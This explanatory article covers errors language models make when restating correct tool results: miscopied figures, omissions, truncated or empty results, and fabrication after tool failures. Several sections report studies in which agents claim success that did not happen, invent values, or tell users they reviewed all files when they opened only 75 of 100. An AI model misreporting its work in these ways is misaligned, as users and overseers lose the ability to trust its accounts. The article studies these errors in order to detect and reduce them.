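# Errors introduced when language models restate correct tool results to users

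## The last step between a correct result and the user

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to generate new text. By itself it can use only what it learned in training and what is in its input, so developers connect it to databases, web services and document collections. The model requests data, ordinary software fetches it, and the model writes the answer that the user reads. The returned data is the tool result, and the model's rewriting of it is the restatement. Sometimes the model restates a correct tool result wrongly, for example by changing a number or leaving out a row.

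Researchers have not settled on one name for these errors. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for detecting them, uses the term "post-tool-call hallucinations". A hallucination is model output that is false or that its source does not support. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (Hoang) uses "structured hallucination" for corrupted fields in tables and records. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "data referencing errors", which models make even when they have understood how a table is laid out.

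### From question to answer

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes tool calling, the general mechanism. The model emits a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, but it never runs the tool itself. The developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation and add the result to the conversation.

OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the same exchange into five steps. The application sends the question and a list of tools; the model replies with a tool call; the application executes it; the application makes a second request that includes the output; and the model either writes its final response or asks for more calls. In the guide's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model calls a weather tool with Paris as the location, and the tool returns a temperature of 25 and the unit C in JSON, a text format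 for structured data. The model then writes "The weather in Paris today is 25C." Even this very simple restatement involves more than copying the tool's output, because the output does not mention Paris and the model had to take the location from elsewhere in the conversation.

Two common arrangements are text-to-SQL and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Text-to-SQL translates a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. According to *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (2026), this gives non-technical users more direct access to the data. In RAG, a search selects passages from a document collection and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. The search may run before the model has written anything. In both arrangements, the last step is for the model to write an answer based on text it has been given.

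Take a sales manager who asks a company's assistant for third-quarter revenue by region, shipped orders only. The model writes a query:

```
SELECT region, SUM(amount) AS revenue, COUNT(*) AS orders
FROM orders
WHERE quarter = 'Q3' AND status = 'shipped'
GROUP BY region;
```

The database returns three rows:

| region | revenue | orders |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1,284,310 | 8,412 |
| South | 948,205 | 6,077 |
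| West | 1,102,977 | 7,350 |

This result is correct in the sense that it answers the call the model made, but it doesn't contain the word "shipped". That condition is in the query, and the model has to carry it over into the answer, as it did with Paris.

The table reaches the model as a string of characters. OpenAI leaves the format of that string to the developer and adds that "The model will interpret that string as needed." The model then produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. If x stands for the whole input (question, call and tool result) and y₁ to y_T for the tokens of the answer, then

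p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁ … y_{T−1}, x)

The model generates its answer one token at a time, and the tool result is only part of the input that determines each token's probability. The result makes the right digits likely, often close to certain, but no separate operation looks up the cell and pastes it in. A wrong token also stays in the answer and influences later tokens. Yang and colleagues observed that a model that has misquoted a table once often repeats the mistake, relying more on its own text than on the table.

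Software could show the returned rows directly to the user without having the model restate them, but this is seldom the default. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026), a study of an award-travel agent, found that every agent framework surveyed either sends the result through the model or requires developers to build the bypass themselves.

### Four kinds of error

An answer is faithful if the result supports every claim the answer makes about it and the answer leaves out nothing the question needed. An answer can be unfaithful in four ways. The example of the fourth assumes that the model's training text included old press releases in which the West was the company's largest region, at about 1.4 million a quarter.

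| Kind | What the manager reads | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | "The North brought in 1,248,310 from shipped orders." | Two digits changed places; the result has 1,284,310 |
| Omission | "Q3 revenue was 1,284,310 in the North and 948,205 in the South." | The West is missing, and so is the limit to shipped orders |
| Embellishment | "The North led with 1,284,310 from shipped orders, driven by strong demand." | The result holds no information about demand |
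| Override | "The West led with about 1.4 million from shipped orders." | The model stated the figure it expected; the result has 1,102,977 |

The distorted figure is 36,000 too low, or 2.8%. The North still comes first and the number still looks like a quarter's revenue, so a reader has no reason to doubt it. A model can also attach a correct figure to the wrong label, for instance by reporting the South's revenue as the West's. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a model asked about an award answered from the column that listed organizations.

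Some omissions matter much more than others. If the model leaves out the West, which accounts for a third of the 3,335,492 total, a manager may well conclude that there are only two regions. Dropping "shipped only" is subtler, because every number stays exact but its meaning changes. An embellishment, such as a claim that demand was strong, may be true, but three rows of totals don't show whether it is.

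An override is a special case of distortion. The two look alike on the screen but differ in where the wrong value came from, which an outsider can only infer. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) makes this easier by having a mock tool return a value that contradicts one the model has probably memorized. If the memorized value then appears in the answer, its source is fairly clear, although Soni uses "memorized prior" as a term of task design and does not claim to identify where inside the model the value came from.

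Three of the labels in the dataset of Ivanov and colleagues correspond closely to this scheme: Answer Mismatch to distortion, Undergeneration to omission and Overgeneration to embellishment. A fourth, Missing Tool, covers offers or claims of actions that no available tool can perform, such as booking a table. To see what mix of errors occurs naturally, they gave 2,500 recorded tool conversations to four small models with downloadable weights, removed the original final answers and had each model write its own. That left 9,163 usable answers. LLM judges (language models that grade other models' output) labeled 2,155 of them as hallucinated:

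| Error type | Share of faulty answers |
|---|---|
| Undergeneration (omission) | 32.7% |
| Overgeneration (embellishment) | 29.8% |
| Missing Tool | 23.3% |
| Answer Mismatch (distortion) | 14.2% |

Answers that flatly contradicted the tool were the rarest type of error. The largest of the four models has 26 billion parameters, so the mix of errors may well be different in frontier systems. Each faulty answer received only one label, so an answer that dropped one row and misprinted another was counted once.

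It is not always clear whether an answer is faithful to the result. "About 1.28 million" doesn't match the result digit for digit, but the result supports it. The total of 3,335,492 isn't in the table but follows from it. Omission is the hardest to judge because it depends on what the question needed. When ten people checked a sample of the *ToolHACE* labels, they agreed with 90% to 97% of them, depending on the category. Some of the remaining doubt was about answers that confirmed a request had gone through but didn't repeat its settings, which is much like leaving out "shipped only".

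### Wrong queries and wrong data

If the model had forgotten the condition on order status, the database would have returned revenue for all orders, and even a faithful restatement would have given the user the wrong figures. Such upstream errors arise before the tool result exists or determine which result the model gets. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors in choosing a tool from errors in calling it, where the model gets arguments wrong, leaves them out or invents them. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), for example, a factory query returned nothing because it contained an invented identifier. An upstream error also occurs in a RAG system when the search retrieves the wrong document, even if the model summarizes that document accurately.

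Comparing the answer with the stored tool result usually shows where an error occurred. If the two agree, the error occurred before the model wrote the answer, so rewriting the instructions for the final answer will not help.

Soni tested the decision to call a tool separately from the use of its result. Each model first saw a question with tools attached and chose whether to call one. If it did, it received a mock result and had to write its answer without further tool calls. Across 750 tasks that required a tool, 18 of the 19 models in the main comparison failed to make a valid call more often than they mishandled the result. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, ignored the result in 30% of tasks. For Grok-4.3, the model with the best overall score, the rates were 11.8% for skipped calls and just under 2% for ignored results and fabricated additions combined. The last step was therefore the smaller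 problem for most models, but the test made copying relatively easy because each task depended on an expected value rather than a long table.

An answer that is faithful to the result may still be false. Lin and colleagues draw on an established distinction between factuality hallucinations, which conflict with verifiable facts, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the input. Either can occur without the other. If some of the North's shipped orders have not yet reached the database, then 1,284,310 is too low and a faithful answer repeats the error. If the press releases are more accurate than the database, an override might be closer to the truth.

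A model should report the number its tool returned, even when it has good reason to doubt that number, because the manager asked what the company's records show. If the records are wrong, someone can find and correct the entry, but if the model silently substitutes another figure, she has a number that matches no record. The model can still state its doubts. It can give 1,102,977 for the West and add that this is well below what older press releases reported, which is faithful to the records and more useful than either number alone. The same reasoning answers an apparent objection to Soni's benchmark, that it scores a model as correct for using mock values that deliberately differ from plausible real ones.

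### Why nobody notices

Monitoring software checks for failed steps, and no step fails when a model misstates a correct tool result. If the query runs, the database returns three rows, and the model finishes its answer, every log entry is marked as a success.

A miscopied number also passes format checks. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* feature makes a model's response follow a schema, which defines the fields a record must have and the values each may take. This prevents the model from dropping a required field or inventing a value outside a fixed list, but a model that miscopies 1,284,310 as 1,248,310 has still produced a valid integer. The "strict" setting in OpenAI's tool calling makes the model's calls conform to the tool's schema and doesn't affect the prose that follows. Hoang makes the same point about agents in production, where the output passes JSON validation and the parsing metrics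 record a success.

The user can't easily catch the error. The manager asked because she did not have the figures, so if the assistant shows only its own sentence, she has nothing to check it against. The log may well contain both the table and the answer, but someone has to build a way to compare them.

Research on tool use also long overlooked this step. Ivanov and colleagues reviewed the main tool-calling benchmarks and found that they score the choice of tool and its arguments but not the final reply. The survey by Lin and colleagues sorts agent hallucinations into five classes (reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and communication) but has no separate class for misreporting a correct result. Grading the final answer still misses some of these errors. When Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on a set of questions about tables, 47% of the responses that misquoted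 or omitted table content still ended in the right answer.

### Basketball reports from 2017

These errors predate tool calling. Data-to-text generation, which turns structured data into prose, dates back to the 1980s and ran into the same errors once it adopted neural networks. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) trained networks to write game reports from basketball box scores, which are tables of team and player statistics. Each game had 628 data records on average, and the professional reports used as examples averaged about 337 words.

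One generated report gave both teams the same win-loss record, 38–26. It described the Rockets as out-rebounding the Rockets, 49 to 49, and placed their victory "in front of their home crowd", a detail the table did not support. The prose was otherwise fluent and read like sports writing.

To measure accuracy, Wiseman and colleagues built a second program that extracted facts from each report and looked them up in the table. Depending on the system, between 47% and 71% of the extracted facts matched. Human-written reports scored 92%, so the measure was probably a little noisy. The networks had a copying mechanism that let them either generate each word from their vocabulary or copy a value from the table. Copying could ensure that a number came from the box score, but the network still had to choose the right record.

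A simple template, a set of fixed sentences with blanks for names and numbers, scored 99% for accuracy. The best network was less accurate but scored higher on BLEU, a standard measure that counts word sequences shared with a human-written text, with 14.5 to the template's 6.9. However, the template reported about 50 facts per game, where the human writers chose about 13, and it put them in the same order every time. Developers now use a language model in the last step to choose what matters and phrase it for the reader, and the model does this by the same word-by-word generation that produced the error about the Rockets' home crowd.

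## What the model is given to restate: clipped, empty and failed results

The sales manager's table had three rows, and the model received all of them. Many results are much longer, and the harness, the program that runs the model's tools and assembles its input, determines how much of them the model receives. If the harness drops rows, the model can copy every value it receives correctly and still mislead the user. When a query finds nothing or a call fails, the model has no values to copy and has to describe the outcome in its own words.

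### Cutting long results

A model's input has a maximum length and every token in it costs money, so developers limit how much of a tool's output goes into it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a default limit of 25,000 tokens per tool response, according to the company's *Writing effective tools for agents*. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) describes two ways to handle longer output. The harness can paste it into the input and cut it at a fixed length, or save it to a file that the model reads in pieces. On questions about a geochemistry simulator with very long reports, agents computed the right value about as often with a saved file and an outline as with pasted text. Although the file kept the whole report available, agents using it gave the right value as their answer less often.

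Cutting a tool result at a fixed length removes whatever comes last. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured the loss in an agent that diagnoses computer faults from Linux activity records. The agent's harness cut results at 6,000 characters, which shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results and left all 3,827 as broken JSON. The fields always came in the same order, so the cut kept removing the same ones. Among the cut results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and a neighboring list in 4.7%. The model had room for more, since its largest input filled less than 6% of what it could accept.

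It is less clear how often such cuts lead to wrong answers. In a controlled test, Sehgal and colleagues found that the agent named the faulty process in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it. The agent compensated for the missing data by making more tool calls, a median of 68 instead of 53. On a production record where the evidence was in a single list, it was right in none of five runs with the cut and three of six without. The samples are tiny, but the difference between the tests makes sense, because only in the first test could the agent find the answer another way. A text-to-SQL assistant that runs one query and then writes its reply can't do that either.

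The repaired harness cut between records and kept part of every field, and none of 864 replayed results broke. This is not yet common practice. Sehgal and colleagues examined seven agent frameworks and found two that cut by position. One keeps the first 500 characters, and the other deletes the middle of anything over 20,000 characters. They found only one component that cut by whole lines and added a notice.

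The wording of the notice seems to matter. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 56,164 tool outputs from coding agents. After a notice with advice, such as a suggestion to narrow the search, agents narrowed it in 76.9% of their next actions, compared with 44.0% after a bare notice, though there were only 50 cases of the latter. Agents may also continue with what they have. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) found no requests for a second portion of a truncated response in one company's logs, but two other sets of logs did contain such requests.

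### Ten rows out of 77

A text-to-SQL agent for Chicago crime data, built by Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, passes only the first ten rows of a result to the model that writes the answer, while the longest correct result in its test set has 77. Suppose a user asks about last year's burglaries in the city's 77 community areas, and the query returns one row per area, from the most burglaries to the fewest. With invented counts, the answers might look like this:

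| What the user wants to know | Answer from ten rows | Answer from all 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Burglaries in the worst area | 480 | 480 |
| Areas with more than 100 burglaries | 10 | 24 |
| Burglaries in the whole city | 3,100 | 7,700 |
| Area with the fewest burglaries | The area in row 10 | The area in row 77 |

The first answer is right only because of the sort order. The last wrongly names the area with the tenth-highest count as the safest in Chicago. Yet each answer follows from the rows the model received, and nothing in those rows shows that the table was cut short. If the harness added "showing 10 of 77 rows", the model could tell the user about the limit or run another query that computes the total in the database. Rao and colleagues list the ten-row limit as a weakness but did not measure how many wrong answers it caused.

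The check from the previous section, which compares the answer with the stored result, can miss this error. As Sehgal and colleagues point out, a log records what the harness delivered to the model, which may be less than the tool produced. The other 67 rows would then be missing from the log too. Records can also be lost before the result reaches the harness. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked public research services for more records per page than the services allow. Six of the 14 services they could test sent fewer records than requested, with a success code and no error.

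Agents often don't mention that they have seen only part of the material, even when they could know it. *MExAS* (2026), a test of exhaustive searches through large collections, checked the final messages from 300 runs. Of 200 runs with GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra in OpenAI's Codex agent, 184 ended without any acknowledgment that the search might be incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged it in 72 of 100 runs. In a security audit described in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6-terra opened 75 of 100 files, told the user that its review covered every route into the application, and never mentioned the other 25. These agents chose how much to read, so they could have found the gap in their own records. When a tool shortens its output without marking the cut, the model has much less evidence that anything is missing.

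### When the query finds nothing

A query can correctly return zero rows. The model can introduce an error if it restates "no records matched this query" as "nothing happened". The second statement is about the world, and it is justified only if the query used the right terms and the database covers the events in question.

The paper *The Semantic Training Gap* describes an agent misreporting an empty result in a simulated factory. A user asked the agent, which ran on Qwen3-32B, for defect trends at the bonding station. The agent searched for a station called BOND-1, but the database listed it as S4, so the query returned zero rows. The agent then reported excellent quality and no detected defects at the station. It also presented a chart of failure modes, although the query had found no failures. The bonding station actually had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

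The invented name was an upstream error, but the restatement made it much harder to spot by leaving out the search condition. If the agent had written "I found no defect reports for station BOND-1", an engineer who knew the plant might have noticed the wrong name. Dropping "shipped" from the sales figures is the same kind of omission.

The error recurred in a test of 72 questions across six simulated industries, in which *The Semantic Training Gap* counted 31 invented identifiers. Of these, 27 led to empty results, which the agent misread as "no data available" or "no issues found". The second reading is less cautious because it tells the user that nothing is wrong. When the software limited the agent to existing identifiers, the agent invented none. The software can also reject a name like BOND-1 before the query runs and return the valid list, S1 to S6, so that the agent can try again with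 S4.

Commercial data services produce the same ambiguity. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied services that answer an unfamiliar search term with zero rows and HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success. One people-search service recognized "vp" but returned nothing for "vice_president". Twelve models answered ordinary questions through live services, and 94 of their runs ended on zero rows. An LLM judge found that 41% of these answers wrongly asserted that no such people existed, 28% without any hedge. When asked how many people work in engineering at US companies, one model replied, "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." Another 12% of answers contained an invented figure. In 11 runs the model tried another search term before answering, but no retry recovered the data.

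Most of the answers did hedge, which is better than a flat denial but leaves the user to work out what went wrong. Li and colleagues advise rerunning the query without the filter. In the factory, that would have returned records for S4 and none for BOND-1. In their experiment, preventing the error worked better than recovering from it. All 88 attempts failed when a search field's description gave only one example of an accepted value, but none of 89 failed when the researchers put the full list of values into the tool's schema.

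An agent can also answer "no" correctly without having searched enough to justify it. *GroundEval* (2026), a test of agents that work with company records, includes questions such as whether anyone wrote a report after a particular incident. An agent that correctly answers "no" passes only if it also searched the places where the report would be. A harness can help by telling the model outright when a search has found nothing, as the one described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) does. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, gives the general rule that the model should never receive a blank result or one of unlimited length.

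### When the call fails

Failed calls are a boundary case for this subject because the tool returns no correct value for the model to misstate. They still show what a model does when the user expects an answer and the result doesn't contain one. Hoang's award-travel agent, for instance, produced whole tables despite missing data.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built 1,024 test items around fictional company systems. Each item asks for an exact value, such as an account balance, that only a tool can supply. The model must call the tool, which always returns something unusable. An honest response reports the failure. The researchers count a response as dishonest if it states a value without a warning or declines for a made-up reason, such as a policy against sharing balances.

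The main results cover the 688 items where the requested value lay within the tool's stated purpose. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a short prompt telling it to base its answer on what the tool returned. It responded dishonestly on 14.10% of the items, or 97 responses, and all but one of these stated a value. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure:

| Failure type | What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
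|---|---|---|
| Redacted | Success status, with "[REDACTED]" as the value | 45.3% |
| Corrupted | Success status, with unreadable text as the value | 23.3% |
| Stale | Success status, with outdated or unavailable data | 18.6% |
| Wrong structure | Success status, without the needed field | 14.0% |
| Empty | Success status, with no usable data | 8.1% |
| Truncated | Success status, cut off before the value | 3.5% |
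| Server error | Error status | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Error status | 0.0% |

When the tool signaled an error, the model always reported it. It made mistakes when it had to infer the failure from a response marked as a success, most often when something else appeared in place of the value. Sethi and colleagues count both invented numbers and repeated unusable content as fabrications, so the 45.3% includes responses that would mislead few readers, such as "The current balance is [REDACTED]".

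The low rate for truncated results may not hold for all clipped results. Those results broke off before the requested value, so the gap was easy to see, but a list that ends neatly after its tenth row gives no sign that anything is missing.

The rate also varied with the prompt. It was 10.17% without the instruction to rely on the tool and 24.67% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular agent framework, although the CrewAI run used a slightly different procedure. Sethi and colleagues checked the prompts of nine frameworks and found none that told the model what to do when a tool fails. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older, small model, and a larger model from the same family did the grading, so the pattern across failure types is more informative than the exact rates.

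A model that sees an error does not always report it honestly. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 tasks that show a model a user's request and a record of a failed tool call, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test program. Some requests were neutral, while others mentioned an expected answer, stressed urgency, forced a choice between options or pressed the model to hide the failure. Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people scored all 3,600 responses.

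Under the basic instructions, 22.8% of responses claimed a success that had not happened, and 28.3% contained details the model could not have known. Among the first three models tested, the false-success rate was 85.0% on forced-choice tasks and close to zero on neutral, urgent and expected-answer tasks. This largely explains the apparent conflict with the zeros in the previous experiment, which did not push the model toward an answer. Stronger models were not safer, since Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest rate under the basic instructions (34.0%) and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest (6.0%).

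### Giving the model a way to report failure

Sethi and colleagues compared three changes to their prompt on the same 688 items:

| Prompt | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Original: rely on the tool's value | 14.10% |
| Original plus an instruction to verify the result | 6.54% |
| Instruction to verify, replacing the original one | 4.51% |
| Original plus a required status line, OK or FAILED | 0.87% |

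The last prompt requires the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. It also lists what counts as a failure, including empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. The researchers attribute the improvement to the named failure state, because the other prompts instruct the model to check the result but give it no alternative to answering. Adding the status line to the prompts of three real frameworks also helped, though less. CrewAI's rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the items held back for this test.

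An application could also read the status line and hold back any answer that lacks it. When the model wrote FAILED on that line, its response was honest more than 99% of the time, but when it left the line out, it fabricated a value in nearly half of cases.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar advantage for structure. A plain instruction to be open about failures cut false success from 22.8% to 9.3%. A format with four required fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) cut it to 0.8%, and the share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%. The format changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

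Neither study included successful calls, so neither shows whether a model with an easy way to report failure would start rejecting good results. Dip and colleagues tested that as well. Their agents asked a catalog service how many records met several conditions, and the service sometimes silently ignored or misread a condition. The harness caught such faults with simple arithmetic. If N(A) is the number of records that meet condition A, then

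N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Take A as "third quarter" and B as "shipped". If the service ignores the order status, all three counts come out the same, say 25,000, and the sum fails. Across seven models with open weights, these were the results:

| What the harness did | Wrong answers when the service was faulty | Correct answers when it worked |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warned the model | 70.1% | 86.3% |
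| Warned it and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the suspect value | 1.7% | 84.9% |

A warning alone helped very little, even though many of the wrong answers mentioned it. Permission to say "cannot be determined" helped a lot and reduced accuracy only slightly when the service worked, but its effect varied by model, with 0% to 59% of answers still wrong. The same permission without the check left 73.3% wrong, because the models then had no evidence that anything was wrong. Withholding the value was the most reliable option, reducing wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5% on three GPT-5.6 models, but it usually leaves the user without a count when the service is faulty.

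## Copying numbers and picking the right cell

The smallest restatement puts a single value from a result into a sentence. Suppose the sales manager asks only for the North's revenue from shipped orders, and the model receives the same three-row table. It has to find the cell where the North's row meets the revenue column and write out the digits, 1,284,310. Often it also rounds the value, converts it to another unit or combines it with other values. Any of these operations can go wrong while the others go right:

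| Operation | What the manager reads | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the row | "The North brought in 948,205." | This is the South's revenue |
| Finding the column | "The North brought in 8,412." | This is the North's number of orders |
| Copying the digits | "The North brought in 1,284,130." | Two digits changed places |
| Rounding | "The North brought in about 1.29 million." | 1,284,310 rounds to 1.28 million |
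| Converting | "The North brought in 1,284 million." | The model wrote "million" for "thousand" |
| Adding | "The three regions brought in 3,235,492." | The model lost a carried 1; the correct total is 3,335,492 |

A program that looks up each number of the answer in the table would catch the swapped digits. It would accept 948,205, which is a real value in the wrong place, and it would flag even the correct total, because the table doesn't contain it.

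### Copying one number

Rao and colleagues measured copying almost in isolation. They used only questions where their Chicago crime agent's query returned a single whole number of at least 1,000, so the model had only one cell to choose from. The model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, repeated the number exactly in 399 of 849 answers (47%). In one case, the query returned a count of 2,158,897 arrests, but the model wrote 2,158,806.

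That answer is off by 91, or 0.004%, and few readers would care. But the error was small only by luck, since a slip in the leading digits would have changed the count by hundreds of thousands. The answer is also not a rounding of the true count. The researchers counted only exact repetitions as correct, so some of the other inexact answers may have been acceptable roundings.

The 47% combines two very different periods. Rao and colleagues compared a simple agent with a fuller one that also filtered questions and validated queries. They gave each agent four prompts in turn and ran every combination five times. In the order of the runs, the results were:

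| Runs | Exact copies |
|---|---|
| Simple agent, first prompt | 11 of 65 (17%) |
| Simple agent, other three prompts | 71 of 341 (21%) |
| Full agent, first prompt | 20 of 110 (18%) |
| Full agent, second prompt, runs 1 and 2 | 8 of 44 (18%) |
| Full agent, second prompt from run 3, then the last two prompts | 289 of 289 (100%) |

Between one run and the next, the model went from copying about one number in five correctly to copying all of them correctly. The average would have been quite different if this change had come earlier or later.

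The cause of the jump is unknown. Rao and colleagues had not changed their code, and they suggest that Groq, the company that hosted the open model, may have changed how it served it. The timing is consistent with this. The jump came in the middle of five runs with the same agent and prompt, so the agent and prompt are unlikely to explain it. However, the researchers had no confirmation of an update and did not try the model on another host. They call the explanation unverified and propose repeating the 27 affected runs in a mixed order.

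The jump also distorted the scores from an LLM judge, which rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it reported the query result. For the full agent with its second prompt, the average was 2.75 in the first two runs and 4.03 in the last three. Because the fuller agent had mostly run later, someone who compared only the overall scores would have wrongly concluded that it wrote better answers.

The study covers one model and one database, and each run contained only about 22 such questions, so the 849 answers are repeated attempts at a small set. It therefore doesn't measure how often models in general miscopy numbers. It does show that a fairly large model can miscopy them most of the time while nearly all its queries run without error, and that copying accuracy can change from one day to the next under the same model name and settings.

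### Identifiers read aloud

A wrong digit does more harm in an identifier than in a revenue figure. An account number with one wrong digit is useless or belongs to someone else, and the context gives readers no reason to doubt it. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested how well voice agents handle such identifiers by running 12 systems through 213 simulated phone calls about flights, hospital staff matters and computer support, five times each.

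Three of the systems use a single model that takes in and produces speech, so the model that receives a tool result also says it aloud. One of these, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5, left the final digit off the ten-digit identifier 3342331444. It also read 358607 as 35807 and confused letters that sound alike, turning the code IXC into IXP. Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live inserted the name "Pavel" into the middle of a visa petition number.

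In seven other systems, a language model writes text and a separate speech synthesizer reads it aloud. The synthesizer can mispronounce a code that the model wrote correctly. Sonic 3, for example, repeatedly pronounced the airport code LAX as "LEX". Checking the model's text would not reveal this error.

Such errors were rare in the best systems. Each system was scored from 0 to 1 on how accurately its speech conveyed the content. GPT-Realtime-1.5 averaged 0.996, and the weakest system, which used a separate synthesizer, averaged 0.913. For the single-model systems, the score covers codes the caller had given as well as codes from tools, so it doesn't measure only how accurately they restated tool results.

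### Choosing the cell

When a tool result contains more than one value, the model also has to choose which to report. Yang and colleagues studied this choice in their work on data referencing errors, which they divide into two types. Incorrect citations are individual values that are wrong, whether invented or taken from the wrong row or column. Omitted information is data left out of the answer, such as one row missing from a list that should include every row.

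In one example, a model was asked which country in a medal table had won the most silver medals. It answered the Soviet Union, with seven, mistaking that country's gold count for its silver count. The table's row for the Soviet Union gave the values 1, Soviet Union, \*7\*, 3, 6 and 16, for rank, nation, gold, silver, bronze and total. The model got the silver count right for all nine other countries, including Sweden, which had the most with four.

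Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 Anthropic model, to look for such errors. They gave it the table, the question, the response and the correct final answer. When they left out the correct answer, it accepted the seven silver medals as correct. Three annotators reviewed 100 of its judgments and on average considered 92.67% of them right.

All nine models made these errors on WTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables:

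| Model | Responses with a referencing error | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.71% | 78.38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.04% | 77.14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.18% | 75.69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.56% | 43.32% |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 19.29% | 76.10% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.52% | 57.76% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 37.96% | 59.78% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.04% | 49.47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46.48% | 55.71% |

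A response counts toward the error rate if it contains an error anywhere, including in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Users often don't see that reasoning, so the rates measure how accurately the models read, and the share of displayed figures that are wrong is probably lower.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors, but the pattern doesn't hold across families. Llama 4 Scout did worst, although the researchers ran a compressed version, which may have hurt its performance. Other researchers made Table-R1-Zero-7B by further training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on table questions, rewarding it for correct final answers. This raised accuracy from 43.32% to 76.10% but also slightly raised the error rate, so rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't teach a model to quote the table carefully.

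The kind of table and task also matters. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Dataset | Task | Responses with a referencing error | Share of those with a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TableBench | Questions about tables | 10.55% | 13.43% |
| WTQ | Questions about Wikipedia tables | 14.04% | 46.89% |
| SciTab | Judging claims about scientific tables | 14.06% | 65.57% |
| ToTTo | Describing table contents in text | 18.45% | Not scored |
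| FinQA | Questions about financial reports | 33.57% | 56.88% |

A test that checks only final answers misses more of these errors on some tasks than on others. In SciTab the answer is only "true" or "false", so a misquoted number often doesn't change it. Qwen3-8B once read 0.714 as 0.704 while checking whether another score, 0.763, was higher, which it was either way. Similarly, if the sales manager asks whether the North outsold the South, a model could answer "Yes, by 1,248,310 to 948,205". The verdict would be right, but one figure would be wrong, and she might use it elsewhere.

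The table's format made only a small difference. Qwen3-8B's error rate on WTQ was 14.04% with JSON, 14.34% with Markdown, and 17.54% with comma-separated values.

Telling the model to be careful helped little. Yang and colleagues instructed it to use only the table, match every cited value exactly, and "not omit, miscite, or fabricate information". The error rate fell from 14.04% to 12.50%, and accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point. That makes sense if the errors are slips, since the instruction doesn't make the right cell easier to find.

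### A critic that compares the answer with the table

About a third of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on WTQ contained a referencing error, but the errors may not have caused the wrong answers. Yang and colleagues tested this by using their judge as a critic to filter out referencing errors and checking whether accuracy improved.

In one experiment, each model answered every question eight times, and the researchers kept the responses in which the critic found the fewest errors. They compared this with majority voting, which takes the most common of the eight answers. The figures below are for WTQ questions where some of the eight responses contained a referencing error and others did not:

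| Model | Average accuracy of all eight | After filtering | Majority vote | Filtering, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.59% | 70.44% | 70.84% | 73.49% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.47% | 61.83% | 62.05% | 65.80% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.02% | 69.89% | 64.06% | 73.11% |

Filtering did about as well as voting for two of the models and better for Llama 4 Scout, and combining the two did best in every case. Careless reading therefore seems to cause some of these models' wrong answers.

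In another experiment, the critic checked a response piece by piece, and the model rewrote any piece that failed, up to eight times. The largest gain was for Distill-Qwen-7B on TableBench, from 54.77% to 66.73% correct. Qwen3-8B gained only 1.80 percentage points on WTQ and 0.43 on FinQA, where its error rate was highest. The researchers conclude that the errors are largely avoidable, because the same model can often get the value right from the same table on another attempt.

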